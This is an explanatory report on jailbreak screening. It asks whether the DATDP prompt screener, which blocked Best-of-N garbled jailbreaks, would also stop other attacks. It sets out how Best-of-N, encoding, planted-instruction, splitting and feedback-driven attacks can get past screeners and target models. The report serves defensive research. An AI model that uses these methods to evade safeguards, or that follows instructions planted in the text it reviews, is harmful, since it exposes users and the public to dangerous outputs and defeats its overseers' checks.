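# Does a prompt screener that stops Best-of-N jailbreaks also stop other attacks?

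## What is a prompt screener, and what is a Best-of-N attack?

A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write replies to messages. Companies that offer these models to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, train them to refuse some requests, including those for help with weapons or malicious software. But people keep finding ways to phrase or disguise a forbidden request so that the model answers it anyway. An input meant to do this is called a jailbreak.

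A prompt screener reads each message before the main model does, then blocks it or passes it on. The main model, which answers the user, is called the target model because it is the one the attacker wants to misuse. Best-of-N jailbreaking (BoN) attacks the target model by sending many randomly garbled copies of one request until one of them draws a harmful answer. Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* that their screener, DATDP, blocked 99.5 to 100% of these garbled prompts. However, attackers have many other methods, most of which don't involve garbling the prompt.

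### The path of a message

A chatbot can screen both the user's message and the model's reply. The input screen runs first, before any reply exists, and in the simplest arrangement it checks only the user's message. If the message passes, the target model receives it, along with the developer's instructions and any earlier turns of the conversation, and writes a reply. The output screen then checks the reply, often alongside the user's message, and can withhold it from the user.

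Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, divide the defence of a model into six stages. The earliest is training, and two others are screening inputs and screening outputs. At the remaining three, a developer can rewrite the user's message to neutralise it, intervene in the model's internal workings while it generates text, or have another model revise the finished answer. Some products can be used at more than one stage, such as WildGuard, a model that labels text as harmful or harmless and can screen either inputs or outputs.

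An input screen has to predict from the request what the answer would contain, while an output screen can check the answer itself, but only after the target has produced it.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI already put such layers of safeguards around Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. The protection varies by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies described a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of requests about biological misuse, but about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. He attributed the difference to companies' deliberate investment in a few categories. So a deployed system can look very robust or weak against the same attack, depending on which subject is tested.

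### Four designs

The most flexible kind of screener is an LLM evaluator, a general-purpose language model instructed to judge whether a prompt is dangerous. DATDP uses an evaluator that checks whether the user's message would be dangerous to answer and whether it tries to trick the target model. The evaluator writes out its reasoning and ends with a yes or a no. DATDP repeats this several times and combines the verdicts. If the prompt is blocked, the user gets an error message. Otherwise, the prompt goes to the target model. This approach requires no training, and a developer who wants to block something new can rewrite the instructions.

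The evaluator can be the same model as the target. Armstrong and colleagues give an example with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. As an assistant, it suggested ways to spread a virus, but as an evaluator it blocked the request and correctly explained why. Evidently a model can recognise a bad request even when it would fail to refuse it, and an LLM evaluator depends on that ability to recognise bad requests.

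A guard model is a language model trained on examples of safe and unsafe text until it reliably produces a label. LlamaGuard is a well-known example, and one version has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), as many as some chat models. This special training does not always beat prompting. McKenzie and colleagues built a classifier by giving a language model instructions and a few worked examples, and it outperformed the guard model ShieldGemma across three attacks and two datasets.

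Some developers instead use a text classifier, a much smaller network that reads a message and returns a score. It doesn't write out any reasoning, so it takes little compute to run on every message. Meta's PromptGuard is an example, although Luo and Han list it with the guard models, and the line between the two groups is vague. Luo and Han also mention a cruder signal, perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a piece of text. A perplexity filter would probably flag a request with scrambled letters but miss a fluent paragraph with the same intent.

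The self-check has the target model assess the user's message itself, without a separate screener. The developer wraps the message in an instruction to assess it before responding. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a published version called SAGE and contrasts it with a gate, its term for a classifier that screens the request and blocks or passes it. SAGE produces the verdict and the answer in a single run of the target. Language models normally choose each next word at random, favoring likelier words, so every new attempt also produces a new verdict, which can differ from the last. DATDP evaluates the message in a separate run that finishes before the target starts, even when one model does both jobs.

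### How Best-of-N works

A Best-of-N (BoN) attack exploits the randomness in a model's answers. A model that refuses a request once may answer it on another try, and small changes to the wording also shift the odds. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) automated this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. A program takes a harmful request and applies random surface changes, called augmentations. It scrambles letters, switches letters between upper and lower case, and replaces some characters, but a reader can still make out the request. The program sends this version to the target model, and a second language model grades the answer as harmful or not. If the answer is harmless, the program tries again with a new random version, until it succeeds or reaches a fixed number of tries, N. The attacker needs no access to the target model's internals and no skill at persuasion.

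The researchers used 159 direct requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark from 2024 that supplies harmful requests and a standard way of grading the answers. They left out requests about copyright and those that depend on accompanying context. GPT-4o graded the answers using HarmBench's instructions. Even occasional grading mistakes are a serious problem over thousands of tries, because one harmless answer wrongly flagged as harmful ends the search and counts as a success, so the researchers also read every flagged answer themselves. They counted an answer as a success if it contained some relevant harmful information, even if it was incomplete, which is fairly generous to the attacker.

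With up to 10,000 tries per request, BoN succeeded on 78% of the requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% against GPT-4o. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, in plain text, worked 0.6% of the time. Within 100 tries, BoN succeeded on 41% of the requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% against GPT-4o. Making 100 tries at every request in the set cost about $9 on GPT-4o.

The method also worked on images and audio. For images, the program put the text of the request in a picture and varied its size, colour, font and position. For audio, it changed the speed, pitch and background noise in recordings of people speaking the requests. The image and audio runs allowed 7,200 tries.

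| Target model | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | does not accept audio |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

We can learn little about prompt screeners from these figures. Hughes and colleagues switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. They did attack two strengthened systems. BoN succeeded on 52% of requests against a model with circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts harmful output from within the model. It succeeded on 67% against Cygnet, a commercial service that combines circuit breaking with undisclosed defences, after some tuning of the developer's instructions.

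When the researchers sent successful BoN text prompts to the same model again, they got harmful answers only about 30% of the time, so the attack depends heavily on luck. Its success rate rises with the number of tries along a fairly regular curve, which many later papers have studied.

### Best-of-N on newer models

All the targets above date from 2024 or earlier. The NeurIPS version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) adds OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, to the systems that BoN defeats. A reply under the LessWrong forum post *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* gives an attack success rate of 69.2% after 3,000 tries for the smaller o1-mini, against nearly 90% for GPT-4o-mini, so reasoning seems to have helped a little.

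Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, ran the text augmentations against GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Within 1,000 tries, they obtained harmful answers to 92.6% of 159 HarmBench requests according to one grader and 88.6% according to another. GPT-4.1-mini is a small, cheap model, so the result may not hold for OpenAI's flagship models of the time, but it shows that developers had not simply patched the problem after the first paper.

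Work from 2026 mostly returns to small open models. Zhang and colleagues ran plain BoN with only 100 tries against three undefended models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It succeeded on 89% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B, 92% on Qwen2.5-7B and 62% on Gemma-2-9B. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, also used models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, but mostly added noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model rather than to the letters. He set the noise level so that roughly 1 to 5% of tries would succeed. His results are therefore evidence about how risk grows with repetition, but they can't be used to compare how robust different models are.

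None of these studies tests BoN on a 2026 flagship model. The closest evidence is in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which tested recent Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. Six fixed disguises, including encodings, ciphers and role-play, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5. The success rates rose to 8.5% and 5.0% when an attacking model kept rewriting the prompt in response to the target's answers. Garbling alone is probably now a poor way to attack these systems on any single try. But each disguise got only one attempt per request, and a low success rate per try doesn't show whether thousands of tries would work on the current flagships. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with a single plain request less than 1% of the time, yet BoN succeeded on most of the requests.

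### Measuring a screener

Suppose an attacker writes one jailbreak prompt for each of 100 harmful requests. A screener blocks 95 of the prompts and passes the other 5, so its leak rate, the share of harmful prompts that it passes, is 5%. The target refuses 3 of those 5 and answers 2, so the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests for which the attacker obtains a harmful answer, is 2%. If the same screener also blocks 6 of 200 harmless messages, its false positive rate is 3%. A report should give the false positive rate with the other two, because a screener that blocks every message has a leak rate of 0% but a false positive rate of 100%.

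Retries can raise the attacker's success rate without raising the leak rate. If an attacker sends ten versions of each of 100 requests and 50 of the 1,000 prompts leak, the leak rate is still 5%. But those 50 prompts may belong to 30 different requests, and if the target answers at least one version of 12 of those requests, the attacker has succeeded on 12% of the original 100. Researchers also call the share of requests that succeed within a fixed number of tries "coverage". Luo and Han point out that published work uses "attack success rate" for the average over single attempts, for success in any of several attempts, and for success with any of several variants of an attack. Two papers can therefore correctly report very different figures for the same defence.

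An attack's measured success rate also depends on the grader. In Franco's study, a panel of five language models rechecked every apparent success, and for one attack on Opus 4.8 it upheld only 15.5% of them. The screener's false positive rate depends on which harmless messages the tester picks. Questions about pasta recipes will produce few false alarms, but collections such as XSTest are a much harder test because they consist of innocent questions that resemble dangerous ones.

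To show that a screener tested on BoN also works on other attacks, such as reworded requests, a tester would have to keep the screener exactly as it was, with the same instructions and the same threshold for blocking. The new prompts should be ones that jailbreak the target without a screener, since blocking a prompt that the target would have refused anyway gains nothing. The tester would also need to report false positives at the same threshold, because a screener that blocks more readily will catch more attacks. The attacker should have as many tries and as much knowledge of the screener as a real attacker could get. If the leak rate stayed low under those conditions, the BoN result would extend to reworded requests. If it rose sharply, the screener may have been reacting more to the garbled text than to the request itself.

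## What did the Best-of-N screening experiment show?

DATDP grew out of a simpler screener that two of its four authors released in December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out. People were already getting around ChatGPT's refusals, often by asking for forbidden material indirectly, such as in the speech of a fictional character. In *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman (2022) proposed that a second language model check each prompt before ChatGPT received it. Many of the objections readers raised then still apply to DATDP.

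### The 2022 prototype

Armstrong and Gorman used ChatGPT as the second model too. They instructed it to play Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, and told it that malicious hackers had written some of the prompts. It had to decide whether to pass each prompt on, answer yes or no, and then explain why. In their examples, it rejected requests for a poem about the best way to break into a house and a story containing a drug recipe, but passed a question about the time in another city.

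The post gives only nine examples, and the pair admitted they hadn't tested the idea thoroughly. Aligned AI, the company they founded, published the post along with their forecasts. They gave a 95% chance that someone would break this exact approach within a week, and a 70% chance that variants of it would still help with the safety of AI short of superintelligence.

Readers on the LessWrong forum broke the checker. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote messages with text that posed as part of the checker's own instructions, and the checker approved them. Gorman replied that the first of these weren't really jailbreaks, because ChatGPT gave nothing dangerous in response. Barnes then wrote one that passed the checker and also got a GPT model to produce harmful text.

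Vladimir Nesov traced the problem to a design in which the instructions and the suspect message reach the checker through the same channel, so it can mistake one for the other. He compared this to SQL injection, in which a database runs commands that an attacker has typed into an ordinary form. Armstrong suggested marking off the message with a new random string each time, but Barnes doubted that this would work against a long message.

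Robert Miles pointed out that the checker gave its verdict before its reasoning. A language model writes one word after another, so an explanation that follows the verdict can't influence it. Armstrong agreed to reverse the order.

Others found the checker far too strict. A reader posting as Unnamed tried four harmless prompts, including one for a sitcom theme song telling the story of Beowulf, and the checker rejected all four. Julian Bradshaw had similar trouble with a request to reword two sentences, and guessed the extra check would double the cost of each query. Another reader noticed that OpenAI already sent ChatGPT's prompts to a separate moderation model. Barnes thought the new checker was mostly just more conservative, and that OpenAI could have achieved the same effect by changing the threshold on its own filter.

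### From prompt to verdict

By 2025 the evaluator's instruction no longer included the Yudkowsky persona or the hackers. Under the new instruction, the evaluator looks for "anything that could be dangerous for an LLM to answer" and anything that might be an attempt to trick or jailbreak the model, and answers yes if it finds either. It now gives its reasoning before its verdict, as Miles had recommended.

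The instruction is in the system prompt, which developers train models to treat as authoritative. The user's message comes separately, between two angle brackets. This partly answers Nesov's objection, but an attacker can type angle brackets too, and the instruction doesn't tell the evaluator to ignore orders inside the message. The evaluator might still recognise such orders as a trick. Armstrong and colleagues didn't test this, since BoN changes the letters of a request without adding orders to the evaluator.

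The objection is still relevant. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models acting as judges remain vulnerable to planted instructions, and that these attacks transferred between open models 50.5 to 62.6% of the time.

DATDP takes 5 votes on each prompt when the evaluator is Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 25 when it is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose answers vary more. Each yes adds 2 points and each no subtracts 1. DATDP blocks the prompt if the total is positive and lets it through if it is negative.

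### The voting arithmetic

With *y* yes votes and *n* no votes, the score is 2*y* − *n*. A prompt is blocked when its score is positive, which happens when more than a third of the votes are yes. Blocking therefore takes at least two yes votes out of 5 (4 − 3 = 1) or nine out of 25 (18 − 16 = 2).

With 5 votes, a prompt passes only if it gets at most one yes vote. If each vote is independently a yes with probability *p*, the chance of blocking the prompt is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5 − 5*p*(1 − *p*)^4. The same binomial reasoning gives the figures for 25 votes.

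| Chance of a yes on each vote | Chance of a block, 5 votes | Chance of a block, 25 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 26% | 5% |
| 30% | 47% | 32% |
| 40% | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 81% | 95% |
| 80% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If the evaluator flags a prompt half the time, using 25 votes instead of one reduces the chance of missing it from 50% to about 5%. But if the evaluator flags a prompt only 20% of the time, using 25 votes makes blocking less likely, with the chance falling from 20% to about 5%.

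Voting reduces random error, but it doesn't help when the evaluator consistently mistakes a disguised request for a harmless one. If an attack lowers the chance of a yes vote below one in three, adding votes makes the attack more reliable.

A panel of different models might do better, because they may not all miss the same attacks. In preliminary experiments in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, committees of judges from a single model family made correlated errors and so reduced attack success much less than mixed committees did. DATDP is an extreme case of this, since every vote comes from one model with one instruction.

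Armstrong and colleagues found that Llama got nearly its best results with about 12 votes. This would make sense if the evaluator's votes were rarely close, but the paper doesn't report vote counts for most of the prompts.

The scoring rule blocks a prompt with a positive score and passes one with a negative score, but the authors give no rule for a score of zero. With 5 or 25 valid votes a zero can't happen, because neither number is divisible by three. But Llama sometimes failed to end its answer with a yes or a no, and the authors discarded those votes. If one of the 25 is missing, 8 yes votes and 16 no votes give exactly zero. The score is also zero if every vote is malformed. With 12 votes, four yes votes and eight no votes give zero even when every answer is valid. Developers who adopt DATDP should probably treat a zero as a block, since otherwise an attacker could benefit from confusing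 the evaluator.

### The six datasets

All the harmful prompts in the experiment come from the 159 HarmBench requests that Hughes and colleagues used. One dataset contains the unaltered requests, and another contains 1,045 garbled versions that Hughes and colleagues published as examples of successful jailbreaks against models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro.

To get more material, Armstrong and colleagues repeated the attack themselves. They made 5,000 garbled versions of each request, 795,000 in total, and sent them all to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A grader judged 26,946 of the answers harmful, or about 3.4%. They then drew 1,000 prompts at random from the successes and 1,000 from the failures. They also made ten fresh garbled versions of each request, 1,590 in all, without checking whether these worked on any target. The last dataset has 250 ordinary prompts,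 to measure false positives.

| Dataset | Prompts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, share blocked (95% interval) | Llama-3-8B, share blocked (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests, unaltered | 159 | 100% (97.71–100%) | 98.74% (95.53–99.85%) |
| Published BoN jailbreaks | 1,045 | 100% (99.65–100%) | 100% (99.65–100%) |
| Replication, successful on Llama | 1,000 | 99.90% (99.44–100%) | 99.80% (99.28–99.98%) |
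| Replication, failed on Llama | 1,000 | 99.50% (98.84–99.84%) | 100% (99.63–100%) |
| Fresh garbled versions | 1,590 | 99.94% (99.65–100%) | 99.94% (99.65–100%) |
| Ordinary prompts | 250 | 0% (0–1.46%) | 0.40% (0.01–2.21%) |

The headline block rates of 99.5 to 100% cover all four datasets of garbled prompts. The 99.5% comes from prompts that had failed to jailbreak Llama, although some of those might work on another try. The evaluators blocked 99.8 to 100% of prompts that had already jailbroken a model.

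The small evaluator did about as well as the large one. Llama-3-8B blocked 99.8% of the prompts that had jailbroken it, and Claude blocked every published prompt, including those that had jailbroken it. This is strong evidence that a small model can screen for Best-of-N prompts, even ones that have jailbroken a more capable model.

### The prompts that leaked

Across the four garbled datasets, Claude let through 7 of 4,635 prompts and Llama let through 3. Most were requests for objectionable speech, such as racist abuse, a pornographic story, or a persuasive article on one side of a political or historical dispute. The exception was a request for help finding garages that strip stolen cars. None were requests for help with weapons or malicious software.

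Some of these are arguably not mistakes. HarmBench counts a one-sided article about a civil war as harmful, but a reasonable person following the evaluator's instruction could decide that it isn't "dangerous". A developer who wanted to block these articles could name them in the instruction.

Other leaks seem to have happened because the evaluators couldn't decipher the prompt. Both evaluators missed the same garbled version of a three-word request for racist abuse, although both had blocked the plain version. The scrambling had probably left too little to recognise. Claude also passed two other garbled versions of this request, one of them by five votes to none. A single prompt can therefore get past two models from different companies, so a panel that mixes models wouldn't catch everything either.

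Five of the prompts that had failed on Llama got past Claude, and four of those had received one yes vote and four no votes. Armstrong and colleagues note that a more conservative weighting would have blocked these four. But it would also have produced more false positives. If a harmless prompt had a 5% chance of a yes on each vote, Claude's five votes would block it about 2% of the time under the current rule and about 23% of the time if a single yes were enough.

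Llama missed 2 of the 159 unaltered requests (1.3%), compared with less than 0.1% of the garbled prompts. Both misses were requests for one-sided political articles. The paper suggests that garbling makes a prompt look more suspicious to the evaluator. Two misses are too few to establish this, and Claude missed none of the unaltered requests. If this is right, though, the high block rates on BoN prompts are partly due to the garbling, and the evaluator wouldn't have that cue with a fluent jailbreak.

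### Limits of the experiment

The main limitation is that BoN was the only attack tested. Every harmful prompt was either plain or garbled, so the experiment doesn't directly show whether the screener stops requests that an attacker has reworded, encoded or split across several messages. The experiment also covered only text, although BoN works on images and audio too.

The attacker in the experiment didn't know about the screener either. Hughes and colleagues, and then Armstrong and colleagues, selected prompts only for their effect on the target model. Nobody kept garbling a request until it got past DATDP or wrote a prompt to mislead the evaluator. The results therefore show how many existing BoN prompts DATDP could stop, but not how well it would withstand an attacker trying to beat it.

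It is also hard to tell which part of the instruction led the evaluators to block prompts. The instruction has them look for both danger and trickery, and Armstrong and colleagues present the search for trickery as setting DATDP apart from other approaches, but they never tested the two parts separately. The evaluators blocked nearly all the plain requests, which contain no tricks, so looking for danger must catch many harmful requests on its own. Either part could have led them to block the garbled prompts.

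The block rates count prompts, while an attacker cares about requests. Claude's 7 leaks came from 4 of the 159 requests, so about 2.5% of the requests had at least one garbled version that got past it, compared with 0.15% of the prompts. The datasets contain only about 29 garbled versions per request, and a real BoN attacker might send thousands. (Only one of Claude's seven leaks is known to have drawn a harmful answer from a target.)

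*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which studies a different LLM evaluator, counts a request as a success for the attacker if the evaluator allows any of the first N versions. Armstrong and colleagues instead estimate that DATDP would make BoN about 500 times harder. Their estimate depends on how the attacker's chances add up over repeated tries.

The confidence intervals are too narrow for a similar reason. They are calculated as if every prompt were an independent test, but thousands of the prompts are versions of the same 159 requests, and an evaluator that blocks one garbled version will probably block the next. With no misses in 1,045 independent prompts, the true block rate could plausibly be as low as 99.65%. If we count requests instead, there are at most 159 independent tests, and the lower bound drops to about 97.7%. That is still a good result,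 but the leak rate on new requests could be several times higher than the 0.35% implied by the first bound.

The grading was also fairly loose. To save time and money, the experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to judge whether its own answers were harmful, where Hughes and colleagues had used GPT-4o. One of the "successful" jailbreaks was the request about garages for stolen cars, and Llama's answer recommended contacting the Johannesburg Chamber of Commerce. The loose grading matters less because the evaluators blocked nearly every prompt, however the grader had classified it.

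The replication may also have used milder garbling. Its augmentation strength was 0.25, while Zhang and colleagues used 0.4 in what they call a faithful reproduction of BoN. The 1,045 published prompts avoid both problems because Hughes and colleagues had made and graded them. Neither evaluator missed any of these prompts.

There is much less evidence on false positives. Llama wrongly blocked one of the 250 ordinary prompts, a question about how to meet women nearby. Claude blocked none, though its true rate could be as high as 1.46%. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless messages a day would block 14,600 of them. Ordinary prompts are also easier to judge than harmless questions that sound dangerous. In the tests in *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, PromptGuard stopped all nine attacks but also blocked every innocent question in XSTest's safe set.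 DATDP clearly doesn't overblock like that on everyday messages, and it does far better than the 2022 prototype did on Unnamed's four prompts. But nobody knows how it would treat a nurse's question about a fatal dose.

### Later tests of DATDP

In the forum post that announced the paper, Armstrong and colleagues described DATDP as "a simple, general-purpose method" for preventing jailbreaks. They said they hoped it would also help against strong adaptive attacks, and they released the code for the Llama version, a notebook for the Claude version and a public interface to it. Other researchers could therefore have easily tested it on other attacks.

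No one seems to have published a test of DATDP against attacks other than Best-of-N. Zhang and colleagues cite DATDP as related work, but they measured other defences, including SAGE and LlamaGuard. Luo and Han compared a wide range of attacks and defences, including a perplexity filter, WildGuard and OpenAI's moderation model, but apparently not DATDP. It also seems to be missing from the comparison in *SoK*. The available evidence on other attacks comes from other screeners, some of which work in much the same way as DATDP.

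## Why did screening work there, and when does the reason carry over?

Armstrong and colleagues attribute DATDP's success to the attacker's conflicting needs. The target model must interpret a prompt well enough to give a harmful answer, but the evaluator must fail to recognise the request. Anything that makes a request harder for the evaluator to recognise will usually make it harder for the target to answer as well. For example, if an attacker scrambles a request for a weapon until the evaluator can't decipher it, the target probably can't either.

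BoN fits this argument well. Hughes and colleagues deliberately kept the garbled requests readable, because a target can't give harmful help with a request it can't read. They think the attack succeeds because the augmentations add variety, not because scrambled letters or mixed capitals have any special property. With 500 tries per request, garbled text succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as resending the plain text, depending on the model. But none of this variety hides the request, so the evaluator reads much the same one every time.

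The garbling may also have served as a warning sign, although the only evidence for this is the two plain requests that Llama missed.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest adding a third demand by having an evaluator check the target's answer too. They tried this with Llama as the evaluator on the answers to 1,000 successful jailbreaks from their replication, and it blocked only 760. They suspect the evaluator was more permissive than the grader that had labelled the answers harmful. It did block the answers to all three prompts in the set that had got past one of the prompt evaluators, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. They also propose automatically rewording every prompt, for instance by translating it into another language and back, but they hadn't tested this.

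### Five conditions

Armstrong and colleagues don't list the assumptions behind their argument. The five conditions below are this report's analysis of what must be true for the argument to hold, not a published result.

Screening works only if the evaluator can read whatever the target can read. BoN meets this condition easily, since even Llama-3-8B could recognise garbled requests that had jailbroken much larger models. Encoding attacks don't meet it, because they put the request into a cipher or notation that the target can decode and the evaluator can't. Using the same model for both roles only partly solves this, because the target may decode the request as the prompt instructs, while the evaluator gives its verdict without decoding it.

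Screening also works only if the harm is visible in the single message under review. Every BoN prompt contains a complete HarmBench request, so the evaluator can see the whole request. Splitting attacks spread a request over several messages or conversations that each look harmless. A more capable evaluator might not help, because the message it is judging may in fact be harmless on its own.

A third condition is that the request still looks forbidden when stated fluently. BoN adds noise but keeps the blunt wording of the original underneath. Semantic attacks change the wording, perhaps by presenting the request as fiction or research. The conflicting-demands argument is weakest for these attacks, because a prompt can be clear to both models and still mislead the evaluator about its purpose. The evaluator can't simply block all such prompts, because novelists and researchers also send honest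 messages that look much the same.

For screening to work, small changes to a prompt mustn't flip the evaluator's verdict. BoN exploits such sensitivity in the target, so the evaluator has to be steadier. DATDP's evaluators mostly were, although Claude blocked one plain request for racist abuse and then passed three garbled versions of it. Optimised-string attacks search for a sequence of characters that changes a model's output when added to a prompt, and an attacker could aim that search at the evaluator to flip its verdict. BoN could also defeat the screener if the attacker kept garbling the prompt until a version got past both models.

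Finally, the attacker mustn't be able to learn from the evaluator's verdicts. Nobody tried to in the experiment, but DATDP's error message starts with "Blocked", so a user can tell that the evaluator, not the target, stopped the prompt. Adaptive attackers use this sort of feedback to find out which changes help. A developer could return an ordinary refusal instead, which would make it harder to tell which of the two stopped the prompt.

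If an attack breaks even one of these conditions, the argument no longer applies, but the attack may still fail. An evaluator that can't read a cipher may still block it as an obvious trick, and a good evaluator may recognize the harmful request behind a cover story. We would need experiments to learn how often this happens.

### Refusing and recognising

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), the best-known account of why jailbreaks work on chatbots, proposes two ways in which safety training fails. Both are relevant to whether we should expect an evaluator to do better than the model it protects.

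One reason jailbreaks can work is "competing objectives". Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. For example, the prompt might include harmless-looking style rules that rule out a refusal. Another reason is "mismatched generalisation". Safety training covers far less than the enormous range of text a model learns from beforehand, so the model can understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse.

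Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. GPT-4 answered 3% of the unmodified requests and Claude answered none. Adding rules that discouraged refusal raised GPT-4's rate to 25%, while reversing the rules lowered it to zero, so the effect came from what the rules said and not just from the extra text. Encoding the requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, succeeded on 34% of them with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude. Combining Base64 with two methods based on competing objectives raised the rates to 56% and 66%. For every request, at least one method worked on each model.

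These are still hypotheses about why the attacks work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two failure modes a prominent explanation but describes the specific causes as not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on mismatched generalisation and hypothesises that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination. If that holds for screeners too, testing a screener against several attack families separately wouldn't show that it can handle a mixture of them.

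Unlike a chatbot, an evaluator doesn't have to help with the request, so competing objectives should affect it less. To the evaluator, a rule that forbids the target to apologise is only text to examine, and it probably makes the prompt look more suspicious.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) supports this with experiments on three small chat models, including the Llama-3-8B-Instruct model that DATDP uses. It compares each model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, at the end of the user's request and just before the reply. When a model wrongly accepted a harmful request, its activity at the end of the request still mostly resembled its activity on harmful requests that it refused. Just before the reply, its activity looked more like that for harmless requests. The model seems to have detected the harm but answered anyway.

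To test whether the first signal represents harm, they gave the models harmless requests, each followed by a question about whether it could cause harm. The models normally answered no. Pushing their internal activity in the "harmful" direction tended to change the answer to yes, while pushing it in the "refusal" direction left it at no. DATDP asks its evaluator a similar question.

Zhao and colleagues also found that certain jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without fully reversing the harm signal. They built a screener that uses the harm signal directly, and it matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 across different jailbreak methods. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation between the two signals in five model families, clearest in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and proposes that some jailbreaks exploit it. These results make it less surprising that Llama could block prompts that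 had jailbroken it. But the finding covers only certain jailbreaks, and one that also lowered the harm signal would probably work on the evaluator as well as the target.

The evaluator still has some competing objectives. It follows instructions, so an attacker can plant orders for it inside the message, as Beth Barnes did with the 2022 prototype. It also has to avoid blocking harmless prompts. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* gives "for educational purposes" as an example of a phrase that strengthens a chatbot's tendency to help. For an evaluator, the same phrase is evidence that the request is legitimate, and the claim will often be true.

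Mismatched generalisation applies fully to evaluators. Guard models are probably more exposed to it than LLM evaluators, because developers train them on a limited set of labelled examples that may not include harmful requests in unusual forms. An LLM evaluator can draw on everything the general model learned in training, but it may still detect harmful requests less reliably in a rare language or a cipher than in plain English.

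Being unable to read an encoded prompt can protect a target model, but it makes an evaluator less effective. In Wei and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo was almost immune to Base64 attacks because it couldn't follow the encoded requests, while GPT-4 could. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had screened prompts for GPT-4, it wouldn't have understood many of them. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they call "safety-capability parity". DATDP's results with Llama-3-8B don't contradict this, because BoN prompts take very little skill to read.

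Their tests also show why testing a defence against one kind of attack is not enough. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play jailbreak they tried but remained vulnerable to many of the other methods. They point to evidence that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play.

### Undecidable prompts and split requests

Some researchers have tried to prove that perfect screening is impossible. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) start from Rice's theorem (1953). According to the theorem, no procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Users can send a language model programs, or step-by-step instructions that amount to programs. No screener could therefore correctly judge all of them by what they would do, such as whether they would act as a virus.

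The theorem rules out only a screener that is right about every program. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory and doesn't strictly apply to real computers. They argue that the difficulty is still real, and point to the long struggle to detect malware. But antivirus software has the same theoretical limit and still stops a great deal of malware. A screener can also block any program it can't analyse, though this causes more false positives.

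Their second proof concerns output screens and doesn't need unlimited memory. Suppose the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user specifies, and the screen doesn't know which code. Any innocent-looking answer might then be an encoded harmful one. If the screen has to block harmful content in every code the user could reverse, it must block either every answer or none.

This proof also has limited force in practice. It assumes that the model applies the code without mistakes, which Glukhov and colleagues say may not hold for a model working without tools. More importantly for prompt screening, the user normally has to tell the model which code to use, and an input screen can read that instruction. Glukhov and colleagues say the proof doesn't cover input screens and wouldn't strictly apply to a screen that checks the prompt and answer together, but they respond that judging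 a complicated instruction of this kind can lead back to the undecidable problem. A developer could still block such instructions without working out what they do.

The paper's argument about splitting requests is probably more relevant to screeners like DATDP. A user breaks a forbidden task into parts that are each permissible, asks for them in separate conversations and assembles the results. The paper's term for these requests is "mosaic prompts", and its main example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each function in such a program can have innocent uses. The screener can judge every message correctly and still fail to prevent the harm, because no single conversation reveals the plan.

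In an extreme version, a model allowed to give only two answers could still transmit a forbidden text one bit at a time, over a very large number of conversations. The model would have to convert text to bits reliably. The input screen would also have to let through some very strange instructions, so this is more of a problem for output screens.

To use mosaic prompts, an attacker also needs to know how the pieces fit together. If the attacker lacks the plan itself, the pieces may be of little use. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a model that will output single letters. An attacker could assemble any forbidden text from them, but only if they already knew the text. The danger of mosaic prompts therefore varies from task to task.

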